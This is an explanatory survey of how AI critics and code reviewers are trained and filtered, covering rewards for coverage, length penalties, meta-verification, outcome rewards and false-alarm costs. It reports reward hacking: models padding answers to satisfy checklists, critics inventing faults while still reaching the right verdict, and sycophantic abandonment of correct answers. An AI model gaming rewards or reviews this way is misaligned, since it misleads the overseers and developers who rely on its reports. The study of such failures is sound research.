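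송 (2026) reports in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* that by December 2026, GitHub had rebuilt its Copilot code reviewer to merge findings from several independent AI reviewers. The top tier uses eight reviewers. With a three-dollar budget, mixing different models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%. These percentages measure recall, not how many spurious objections the additional reviewers contributed.

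## Training rewards that encourage extra objections, and rewards that discourage them

Training shapes the critiques that a critic tends to write, and a search such as FSBS depends on those critiques. A critic learns to add objections if they sometimes raise its reward and never lower it.

### How extra objections raise a reward

Suppose a program has four known faults, and a critique's reward is its recall, the share of those faults it mentions. A critique with three objections, two of them real, scores 0.5. Another with ten objections, three of them real, scores 0.75. Its seven false objections don't lower the reward, because the reward doesn't measure precision. Even a guess with a 5% chance of matching an unmentioned fault is worth adding, because it raises the expected reward by 0.0125 and can never lower the reward.

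Developers often use checklists like this to train models on open-ended questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions. Judges who had the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that 90.2% of the checklists' weight was on things an answer should include, and that longer answers satisfied more of these items. The experiment did not involve critiques, but a critic rewarded for coverage has the same incentive to write more.

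A reward for the overall verdict alone has a different weakness, because it doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. A critic that correctly calls a proof invalid gets the same reward whether the fault it cites is real or invented.

When people rate whole critiques, padding alone can raise the rating. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested this with ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. They lengthened the reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned each of 458 NeurIPS 2022 reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. On a scale from 1 to 7, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73, according to the study's 2023 preprint.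 Padding had the largest effect on ratings of whether a review covered everything it should.

The padding contained no extra objections, so the trial does not show that people like spurious ones. But a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward length as if it were thoroughness.

Many model judges also prefer longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. Some of the longer summaries may have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) controlled for this by adding elaboration but no new facts to 50 responses. Three of the judges favored the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. People may be somewhat less susceptible than models. In comparisons of spoken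 dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 12.9% in human raters and 17.3% in model judges.

These preferences don't make long critiques inevitable, since CriticGPT became more concise in training.

### A penalty for length

In *Sphinx*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to review code, using a reward based on a checklist and a penalty for long reviews. They started from changes that programmers had already merged. A language model wrote its own version of each change and compared it with the merged code. It turned the differences into review comments, then turned those into a checklist of small points that a good review of its version should make. If the two versions were equally good, the correct review was "No comment."

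During reinforcement learning, another model judged how many of the checklist's points a review addressed. The reward was

γ × checklist score

where γ is a multiplier that depends on length. It stays at 1 while the review is within a set multiple of the reference length. For much longer reviews it falls quadratically, so each further increase in length costs more than the last, until it reaches a floor.

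The paper does not give the penalty's settings, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the multiplier γ is 1 up to twice the reference length and 1 − (r − 2)²/4 beyond that, where r is the review's length divided by the reference length. A review that covers five of ten points at 1.5 times the reference length scores 0.5. One that covers six points at three times the reference length scores only 0.45, because γ is 0.75. At that length, a review would need to cover seven points, scoring 0.525, to score higher than the shorter one.

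The reward produced modest gains. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, scored 22.5 out of 100 on the team's benchmark before training, 24.1 after learning to imitate the reference reviews, and 25.7 after reinforcement learning with the new reward. The 14B version scored 25.2, 28.4 and 30.2 at the same stages. The paper's headline improvement of up to 40% comes from a version of GPT-4o trained by imitation, without the reward.

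Zhang and colleagues also trained the 7B model without the length penalty. Its benchmark score hardly changed, at 25.4, but its word overlap with the reference reviews fell from 11.5 to 3.3. They attribute the fall to extremely wordy reviews that superficially matched the checklist. The penalty therefore seems to have removed much of the text without reducing coverage. Word overlap doesn't measure how much of that text was false or trivial rather than just wordy.

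The benchmark gives critics some incentive to avoid false objections. Of its 2,500 pull requests, 10% contain no bug, and a review of these gets credit only if it makes no suggestions. They make up a tenth of the total score, so a critic that objects to everything loses at most 10 points. On the other 90%, false objections don't lower the score because only coverage counts. The published scores combine both parts, so they don't show how often the trained models correctly made no suggestions.

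A length penalty also doesn't depend on what an objection is about, so a critic can add false positives without penalty as long as it stays below the limit. Some of the checklists reward nitpicks. One sample checklist from Zhang and colleagues has two items, a stricter data type for some configuration fields and written descriptions of those fields, so a reviewer can earn half the credit by asking for documentation.

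Above the limit, the penalty can discourage real objections when code has unusually many faults. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove useful content, and that correcting one bias in a reward can shift training toward another. For example, a critic that is no longer rewarded for writing more might still be rewarded for sounding more certain.

### A penalty for false and unnecessary sentences

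A reward can include precision directly. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, divide an answer into sentences and count a sentence as good only if it is both factually correct and necessary. Precision is the share of good sentences, and recall is still coverage of the checklist. With equal weight on each, the reward is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This formula reverses the order of the two critiques of the program with four faults. The short critique has 67% precision and 50% recall, so it scores 0.57. The long one has 30% precision and 75% recall, so it scores 0.43.

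The method also discourages repetition. Each point on the checklist has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If five sentences address the same point, each gets a fifth of a unit and may fall below the threshold for being necessary.

Ryu and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions. It made answers 2.6 times shorter than training on coverage alone did, with similar coverage. On one set of medical questions, a judge preferred answers from the model trained this way to the untrained model's 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the model trained on coverage alone.

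Nobody has shown that the same reward works for critiques, but its two conditions correspond closely to the two kinds of spurious objection, since false positives are incorrect and nitpicks are unnecessary. Necessity would probably be harder to judge than correctness. The models that Ryu and colleagues considered as graders agreed only moderately with stronger models on whether a sentence was necessary, and more closely on whether it was correct.

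### Checking the critic's reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a second model to check whether a critic's objections were true. Their critic, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek, reads a mathematical proof, summarizes its problems and then gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale. The first version of the reward was

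R_format × R_score

R_format is 1 if the critique has the required parts and 0 otherwise. R_score is 1 minus the difference between the critic's score and the experts' score.

Shao and colleagues point out that, under this reward, a critic can earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the problems. Suppose a proof divides by a number that might be zero, and the experts scored the proof 0. One critic overlooks the division, wrongly claims that the proof misuses an inequality, and scores the proof 0. Its reward is 1 × 1 = 1. Another critic finds the division but treats it as a minor omission and scores the proof 0.5. Its reward is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so training favors the first critic even though the problem it reported doesn't exist.

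Meta-verification adds a third factor:

R_format × R_score × R_meta

A meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. If it identifies the complaint about the inequality as false and sets R_meta to 0, the first critic's reward falls from 1 to 0 because the factors are multiplied. If they were added, the critic would keep its credit for the correct score.

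To train the meta-verifier, experts rated the first critic's analyses at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, which would explain why a model can usefully supervise a critic of similar ability.

Training with the third factor raised the average rated quality of the critic's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in scoring proofs stayed the same. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also produced these quality ratings, so some of the increase could reflect the critic learning what that model accepts.

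A study of checklist rewards by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests how serious that problem can become. They measured how often three stronger judges all rejected the credit a model had newly earned on checklist points. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of rejected credits rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a fifth of the wrongly credited cases across all their experiments, the grader had accepted an answer that only touched on the right topic. A meta-verifier with the same weakness would accept vague objections.

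Some indirect evidence suggests that DeepSeek's meta-verifier is reliable. In the last two rounds of training, the team used it to help score new proofs without human experts. The critic reviewed each proof many times, the meta-verifier checked every review that reported a problem, and the proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reviews supported. In quality checks, these scores matched expert judgments well.

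Shao and colleagues also applied the reward to a model that critiques its own proofs. Without this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. In the new reward, the proof accounts for 76% and the self-critique for 24%. If the proof is fatally flawed, a self-critique that rates it perfect gets none of the 24%, while one that identifies the real flaws and scores the proof 0 can get all of it.

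Meta-verification is less suited to catching nitpicks. If a critique identifies a fatal error and adds a true remark about notation, both problems exist and the fatal error justifies the score, so the meta-verifier may have no reason to lower its rating of the critique.

### Comparing objections with experts' notes

A meta-verifier can check a critique more easily if it is given the errors that experts found in the proof. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read model-written proofs at university level and marked the first fatal error, along with any minor errors before it. The meta-verifier compares a critique with these notes instead of judging the proof on its own, and it agreed with human assessments of the critiques 96.7% of the time.

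Under their definition, an objection is a false positive if it concerns a step that the experts did not mark, if its reason does not match the experts' reason, or if the proof's text does not support it. The experts did not have to annotate steps after the first fatal error, so an objection to one of those steps is a false positive only if the text does not support it. The meta-verifier then assigns one of four rewards.

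| Critique | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts a correct proof, or finds every relevant error with no material false positive | 1 |
| Finds the fatal error but misses some minor ones, or adds a few minor false positives | 0.75 |
| Rejects a flawed proof but misses the fatal error, or adds material or numerous false positives | 0.5 |
| Reaches the wrong verdict | 0 |

The critic that invented a problem with an inequality would score 0.5 here because it was right to reject the proof, which is a milder penalty than a zero for R_meta. A critique already at 0.5 also loses nothing by adding more false positives, as long as its verdict is right.

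The benchmark results confirm that critics often reach the right verdict for poor reasons. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score on them fell to 55.1 when the meta-verifier also graded its reasons, giving partial credit as in the table. In 94 of its 95 false rejections, it nitpicked by treating something like a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a substantive error.

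Kong and colleagues used the four-level reward to train a critic from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model. They tested it on 94 proofs held out of the training data.

| Version of the critic | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Four-level reward | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Four-level reward, plus more difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
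| The same, plus repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| The same, accepting a proof only if eight checks agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Checking the reasons helped the critic reject 4.8 points more of the flawed proofs, though that is only a few proofs on a test this small. This check hardly reduced false rejections, even though it penalizes false positives. Both rewards left the critic harsher toward correct proofs than before training.

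Changing the training data reduced false rejections much more. Most of the annotated proofs contained errors, which encouraged the critic to reject, and adding more difficult proofs made this worse. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples. False rejections fell from 43.2% to 18.6%.

The test measured only verdicts, so it does not show whether the trained critic raised fewer false positives in proofs it correctly rejected.

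### Rewarding what happens after the critique

A developer can have another model revise the answer using the critique and reward the critic if the answer improves, instead of checking each objection. This requires recording how good the answer was beforehand. Otherwise, a critique that left a correct answer alone gets the same credit as one that led to a correction.

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond well to criticism of their answers to scientific questions, and separated four possible outcomes. The criticism came from fixed templates that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed agreement, so they did not train a critic.

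| Answer before criticism | Answer after criticism | Name | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correction | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1 |
| Correct | Correct | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |

A reward based only on the final answer gives a model the same credit for correcting a wrong answer as for keeping a correct one under criticism. It also scores a model that abandoned a correct answer the same as one that stayed wrong, although only the first got worse by giving in to unfounded criticism. The penalty for staying wrong is small because when Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, the model made fewer corrections and abandoned more correct answers.

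In one successful correction, a model had to say how many peaks a certain carbon compound would produce in a laboratory measurement, and it answered three. When asked to check its answer, with no hint, it corrected a mistake about the molecule's symmetry and changed its answer to five, which was correct.

Training raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy after criticism from 45.4% to 55.6% across three sets of questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B improved from 38.2% to 51.5%. The team also added the parts of the method to the 9B model one at a time. Before training, criticism raised the model's accuracy by an average of 0.11 points. Rewarding the final answer increased this gain to only 0.17 points, while a reward that distinguished the four outcomes increased it to 4.21 points.

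With that reward, the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 3.33% of questions. Tuning the weights and concentrating training on the response to criticism reduced this rate to 1.68%. Adding the last part of the system, a separate model that decides the final answer, raised it to 4.58%. The complete system made more of these harmful changes than the untrained model, whose rate was 2.68%, but it also corrected 13.54% of answers, up from 2.78%.

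The weights would need to change to suit a critic. If a critic made a false objection to a correct answer and the other model ignored it, the outcome would count as robustness and the critic would earn 0.6, even though the other model deserves the credit.

*ProCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to an actual critic, which comments on a model's attempts to detect sarcasm in pictures with text. A fixed model revises its reasoning after reading the critique, and part of the critic's reward depends on whether the revision makes a verifiable correction. Feedback that produces no improvement counts as neutral. *RefCritic* also combines a reward for the right verdict with one for successful revisions.

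Treating useless feedback as neutral can still discourage nitpicks, because the training method compares several critiques of the same draft, and a nitpick that changes nothing scores lower than a critique that fixes a mistake. But if the draft is already correct, there is no mistake to fix, and this part of the reward gives a harmless nitpick zero, the same as raising no objection.

Another difficulty is that an answer may improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measured this for creative and practical writing. Qwen3-8B revised its own drafts after different kinds of feedback, and an automated evaluator scored the results. The unrevised drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

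| Feedback on the draft | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critique from a large untrained critic | 1.49 |
| Critic trained on the quality of the critique alone | 1.90 |
| Critic trained on whether the revision was better | 2.11 |
| Critic trained on the critique and revision together | 2.78 |

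Drafts revised without a critique improved by 0.97 points, nearly half the improvement from the critic trained on revisions. Drafts revised after critiques of the wrong text still improved by 0.55 points. Before-and-after scores would make these irrelevant critiques look slightly helpful, although the drafts would have improved more without them. Comparing several critiques of the same draft removes much of this error on average, but chance can still determine which revision turns out best.

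The most successful critic in the table was trained on scores from a judge that was given the task, draft, critique and revision together. The judge scored each critique on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the text improved. A critique of an imaginary weakness should therefore score badly even if the revision is better than the draft.

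The advantage was smaller in the study's main experiment, where the researchers used the revisions to train the writer. Writers trained with help from the critics in the last three rows of the table scored 75.2, 75.6 and 76.0, respectively. When the researchers alternated between training the critic and the writer over three rounds, the writer scored 76.7. These results show which reward led to better revisions, but the study did not count false positives or nitpicks, so they don't show which reward produced the fewest.

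An outcome reward can also favor easy requests over important ones. In one example from Kim and colleagues, two critics commented on a martial-arts story. The larger critic asked for coordinated changes to the symbolism, a rival's role, the climax and the ending. A judge rated its critique higher than the smaller critic's (9.00 versus 8.33), but the writer carried out much less of it (rated 3.50 versus 8.75). Similarly, in code review, a request to rename a variable might earn more reward than a correct objection to the program's design if the revising model can only handle the renaming.

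### The same objection under different rewards

The table shows how each kind of reward would probably treat one more objection in a critique that has already found a serious fault.

| Added objection | Checklist with length penalty | Meta-verifier without notes | Comparison with experts' notes | Outcome of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fault | No cost below the length limit | Lower reward if the meta-verifier notices | Usually a lower reward | Lower reward only if the revision suffers |
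| True nitpick | No cost below the limit, or a gain if it is on the checklist | Usually no cost | Possibly a lower reward | Usually no cost |
| Real fault missing from the reference | No gain, and a cost above the limit | No cost if the meta-verifier recognizes it | Possibly a lower reward | A gain if the writer fixes it |

An outcome reward and a meta-verifier could complement each other. The outcome reward gives credit for fixing a fault that nobody had listed, while the meta-verifier can penalize an invented fault that did no visible damage. Neither does much to discourage harmless nitpicks, which would require judging whether an objection is necessary, as Ryu and colleagues' reward does.

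Checking a critic against experts' notes is the firmest guard against invented faults, but it can also penalize the critic for being right. Huang and colleagues found from GPT-5-mini's objections that human graders can miss critical errors. If the notes used for training have similar gaps, Kong and colleagues' reward would give such objections zero, because the critic would be rejecting a proof marked correct in the notes.

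## Filtering objections and deciding which to report

Even a well-trained critic raises objections that may be wrong or may not matter, so its developers have to decide which ones a reader should see. Trębacz and colleagues express this decision as a formula. They want OpenAI's code reviewer to report findings that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

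They publish no values for the costs. Suppose a programmer needs 5 minutes to check an objection, and a false alarm wastes another 15, for example on an unnecessary change.

| Objection | Chance it is correct | Minutes saved if correct | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely serious bug | 0.8 | 60 | 48 − 5 − 3 = +40 |
| Near-certain nitpick | 0.95 | 2 | 1.9 − 5 − 0.75 = −3.85 |
| Unlikely serious bug | 0.2 | 60 | 12 − 5 − 12 = −5 |

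The nitpick is almost certainly true, but the problem is too minor to justify the time it takes to check. A filter based only on whether objections are true would keep it.

If p is the chance that a 60-minute bug is real, reporting it breaks even when 60p − 5 − 15(1 − p) = 0. That gives 75p = 20, or a probability of about 27%. In general, the break-even probability is

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

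Under the same assumptions, a bug that would take ten hours to clean up is worth reporting if the probability that it is real is just over 3%. An issue that would take less than five minutes to clean up is never worth reporting, even if it is certain to be real. A single confidence threshold for all objections would therefore hide some serious risks or let through many nitpicks. The length setting in FSBS also ignores severity.

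The formula also implies a best length for a critique. In the earlier example, the ten objections' chances of being real fall from 0.95 to 0.1. If each objection concerns a 60-minute bug, the first six are above the 27% threshold. Reporting those six is worth about 176 minutes on average, compared with 139 for the first three and 138 for all ten.

False alarms do more harm as they accumulate. Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025), in *uReview*, their account of Uber's code reviewer, write that programmers who see many false positives start to ignore the tool, so its correct objections are wasted too. False alarms can also undermine a whole reporting system. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), it closed that scheme permanently after AI-generated reports pushed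 the share of reports confirmed as real flaws below 5%.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues trained their reviewer as part of the models behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They chose a default balance between precision and recall, which they call an opinionated guess. Developers can change it with written instructions, either in the request or in a file that applies to a whole project. Stricter instructions raise precision but lower recall.

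GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when the team let it read the whole project and run code. More access does not always help, though, since the models in AACR-Bench missed many more faults when they could search the project.

Training for code review improved the results further. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a test in which experienced engineers rated review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, the specially trained model, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than those from GPT-5. But GPT-5 was given a default prompt and only the changed code, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training.

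The ratings are also uncertain. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. The team therefore also looks at how programmers respond to comments on their own code. Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 53% for changes written by people and 46% for changes that Codex generated in the cloud.

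More reasoning also reduced the reviewer's false alarms, presumably because it could test a suspicion before reporting it. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious issues that people had confirmed. Cutting the reviewer's token budget hurt its performance more when a model had written the code.

OpenAI's greater tolerance for false alarms in training fits the formula. No programmer has to read a training critic's objections, so checking them takes almost no human time. If checking took no time and a false alarm wasted the equivalent of 3 minutes, the break-even probability for a 60-minute bug would fall from 27% to about 5%. Training critics can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the author wanted.

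Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one critic for both jobs. A model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may become overly cautious, which would frustrate people if the model also reviews their code.

### Scoring comments before anyone reads them

Another approach is to let a critic write freely and have a model judge each comment before it reaches a programmer. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, built a system like this for a company with nearly 400 million daily users. It works as follows:

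1. Three reviewer models read the changed code, along with related lines that a program has extracted from the project, and write comments.
2. Each reviewer scores its comments from 1 to 7 on whether they are nitpicks, whether the problem is fake, and how serious the problem is. Low scores are bad. The system deletes any comment that scores 4 or less on either of the first two questions.
3. The system sorts the remaining comments by seriousness and keeps each reviewer's top five.
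4. Another model merges the three lists and deletes comments that only one reviewer made.
5. A validator model looks at the code again, rescores the surviving comments and deletes more of them.

The scale comes from CriticGPT's rating form. If a 4 still means "I'm unsure", the system deletes doubtful comments like those that CR-Bench's loop kept.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on old code changes that had introduced faults costly to the company. The published percentages fit a set of 45 changes. With LLaMA 3.1 405B in every role, Lu and colleagues got these results:

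| Stage | Costly bugs found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all comments | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| One reviewer, low-scoring comments deleted | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| One reviewer, top five comments | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Three reviewers, merged | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| Three reviewers, merged and validated | 20.0% | 75.4% |

The complete system found little more than half as many costly bugs as one unfiltered reviewer. The validator alone reduced the number found from 14 to 9.

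The published figures fit together exactly if, in the false-alarm rate, every comment about anything other than the costly bug counts as a false alarm and a change with no comments counts as zero. On this reading, before validation, 14 changes had a comment on the costly bug, 30 had only false alarms and 1 had no comments. After validation, the numbers were 9, 30 and 6, so the validator did not reduce the number of reviews with only false alarms. Some of those comments may have described other real faults, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower.

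How much the validator helps depends heavily on the model. With Mistral Large, it lost none of the 12 bugs found and lowered the false-alarm rate from 91.1% to 87.1%. With Qwen2, it lost 6 of 18 bugs and the rate barely moved, from 91.2% to 90.6%. With the smaller LLaMA 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 84.4% to 37.0%, mostly because 28 of the 45 reviews were now empty, and the number of bugs found fell from 9 to 1.

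Lu and colleagues attribute the wrongly deleted comments to causes including slightly misplaced comments, limits on how much text the model could read, and random variation in scores. All the models date from 2024, so a newer validator might delete fewer comments about real bugs.

Requiring two of the three reviewers to agree can also discard real findings, since repeated reviews by one model found different faults in SWR-Bench.

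### Using programmers' past reactions

Uber's uReview filters comments partly by what its programmers have found useful. One assistant writes comments about bugs, another about breaches of Uber's coding conventions, and a third about security flaws. Another model then gives each comment a confidence score. The minimum score a comment needs depends on the assistant, the programming language and the type of comment. uReview then merges similar comments, and a classifier assigns each one to a category and suppresses those in categories that programmers have rarely found useful.

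Comments on readability, minor logging changes, small performance gains and style got poor ratings, while comments on bugs and missing error handling did better. The category filter is a rough substitute for the "cost saved" term in OpenAI's formula because it estimates a comment's value from earlier comments of the same type. It can therefore suppress a rare important comment in a poorly rated category, such as a complaint about a variable name that led the author to use the wrong value.

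Programmers who rate uReview's comments mark 75% of them as useful, and authors address about 65% in the same code change. Roy Choudhary and colleagues compare the 65% with 51% for human comments, but the human figure is stricter because it counts only comments that the author both considered a bug and addressed.

The 65% comes from an automatic check. The system reviews the final code five more times and counts a comment as addressed if none of these reviews repeats it, with adjustments for deleted code. This avoids relying on programmers to report what they did, but a comment can also disappear by chance. If uReview makes a false objection in 20% of its reviews, the chance that five independent reviews all omit it is 0.8^5, or 33%, even if nobody changes the code. For an objection that appears in half of the reviews, the chance is 3%.

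Uber also measures precision and recall on a set of code changes with known issues, and uses the results to choose models. The best combination had Claude 4 Sonnet writing comments and o4-mini-high grading them. Using GPT-4.1 as the grader instead lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, by 4.5 points. Uber doesn't publish the recall figures, so outsiders can't tell how many real faults the filters remove.

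Some filtering can happen in the prompt. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven specialized reviewers, whose prompts list what not to report. The security reviewer's prompt, for example, excludes theoretical risks that require unlikely conditions. A coordinating model then merges duplicates and drops nitpicks, speculation and false positives. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code.

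Over one month, this system made 131,246 reviews with an average of 1.2 findings each. The reviews were short, but 55% of the findings that Cloudflare breaks down by severity were in the mildest category, "suggestion". Engineers overrode the system on only 0.6% of code changes, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, because the system still approves an otherwise clean change that has a warning. Cloudflare publishes no precision or recall figures.

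### Deleting only what the code contradicts

Li and colleagues designed a more cautious filter for OpenCodeReview, Alibaba's open-source code reviewer. Fixed rules select the files to review, and a separate agent examines each one, searching the rest of the project if needed before it writes comments. The same language model then acts as a "reflector", which is given only the comments and the changes to that file.

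The reflector deletes a comment only if the changed code directly contradicts it. For example, it should delete a comment claiming that a function never closes a file if the changed code clearly closes it. If the claim depends on code elsewhere in the project, the reflector keeps the comment because the agent may have seen evidence that the reflector can't see. The reflector cannot add comments, and if the system cannot read its answer, every comment stays.

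Li and colleagues withhold the agent's earlier findings because a model that rechecks its work with the same information tends to confirm its first conclusion. The narrow test should keep reports of real faults, but it removes few nitpicks, since the code does not contradict a trivial remark that is true. It also fails to remove false claims about other files.

An evaluation on the 200 pull requests in AACR-Bench compared OpenCodeReview with the review functions in Claude Code and Codex. The table shows results for three of the six models.

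| Model | System | Comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | OpenCodeReview | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Claude Code | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude 4.8 Opus | OpenCodeReview | 465 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| Claude 4.8 Opus | Claude Code | 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% |

With Claude 4.6 Opus, Claude Code wrote 5,091 more comments than OpenCodeReview and found 134 more of the known issues, or one for every 38 extra comments. If checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15, the extra comments are worth reading only if each real issue found saves more than 12 hours. Some comments that matched no known issue were probably correct, which would lower that threshold.

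The GPT-5.5 results go against the usual trade-off. OpenCodeReview wrote nearly three times as many comments as Codex and was still more precise.

Li and colleagues credit the reflector with raising precision while preserving recall. However, the systems they compare also differ in how they select files and in the tools and instructions they give the model. The team did not run OpenCodeReview without the reflector, so it is unknown how much the reflector contributes or how many real faults it deletes.

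### When models agree on a false objection

A filter that relies on a model's judgment can repeat the critic's mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that more than 80 AI agents, including some whose job was to argue against the finding, agreed that there was a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Repeating the review often gives the same wrong answer. Farrag sampled second verdicts on correct programs that a model had rejected, and only 28 of 167 rejections became acceptances. Meta-verification has the same weakness if the second model misreads the proof the way the critic did.

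The fix-guided filter avoids some of this by running the code. But Farrag points out that a project's existing tests may not cover the behavior a new change adds, so they may not show whether an objection to the change is correct.

### People as a filter

People can also remove bad objections. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts for McAleese and colleagues mainly deleted comments, and their critiques struck a better balance between finding real bugs and reporting false ones than CriticGPT alone did at any search setting.

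The overall ratings don't show that removing spurious objections made raters like the critiques more. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made, raters preferred the edited critiques to critiques by people working alone in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to the same kind of human critique in 62.8%. The difference is within the margin of error, and neither figure compares edited and unedited critiques directly.

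People can also dismiss objections that are correct. Trębacz said she had several times thought a Codex comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right. A programmer with less time would have recorded those comments as false alarms.

OpenAI's formula gives a correct objection its full value, which assumes that the reader will recognize it as correct. If readers act on only half of the correct objections, reporting a real 60-minute bug saves 30 minutes on average, and the break-even probability rises from 27% to 44%. An hour of checking would cancel the saving even for an objection certain to be correct.

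Official answers can mislead people in the same way. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examines 27 cases in which AI reviewers rejected a supposedly correct program repair. In 18 cases, the reviewer had found a real defect that was also in the project's official repair. Another 5 objections described real defects outside the issue the repair was meant to solve, and 1 described a real defect within it. Only 1 claimed a defect that does not occur, and 2 could not be verified. The count of 5 is the least certain because the people who classified the objections often disagreed at first about which defects went beyond the issue.

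### What acceptance rates leave out

Programmers reject AI code reviews for several reasons. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, rejected 56.3%, and discussed the other 7.3%. When they rejected comments about maintainability, they cited a clash with their coding practices (31.6%) more often than an invalid suggestion (25.1%).

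*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) similarly finds that the most common reason for not adopting an AI comment was that the code's author had chosen the design deliberately, and the second was that the suggestion was incorrect. Core developers, who know a project best, made 81 of the 112 rejections based on design. Many of these comments probably described the code accurately but objected to something the code's author wanted.

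Other comments get no verdict. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 45% of developers said they frequently saw AI comments with no response from the code's author. Counting these comments as rejected would make an AI reviewer look worse than it is, while excluding them could make it look better than it is.

The figures of 36.4% for CodeRabbit, 52.7% for OpenAI and 65% for Uber don't provide a ranking of the three reviewers, because they come from different programmers and projects and are based on different definitions of success.

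Acceptance rates also don't account for faults the reviewer never mentions. In the example with ten objections, a critic that reported only the first three would have an expected precision of 88% but leave out 41% of the real faults in the full list. Its acceptance rate would probably rise even though it would be less useful for finding bugs.

Researchers can measure missed faults by starting from bugs that people have confirmed. Yang, He and colleagues collected 1,000 such bugs from open-source projects for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) and traced each one to the code change that introduced it. AI reviewers examined these changes without being told that each contained a bug, and ranked their findings by severity. A reviewer got credit if one of its top five comments identified the known bug.

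The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people had discovered later. An additional reviewer would be most valuable for catching the later bugs, since human reviewers had already missed them. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from a large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

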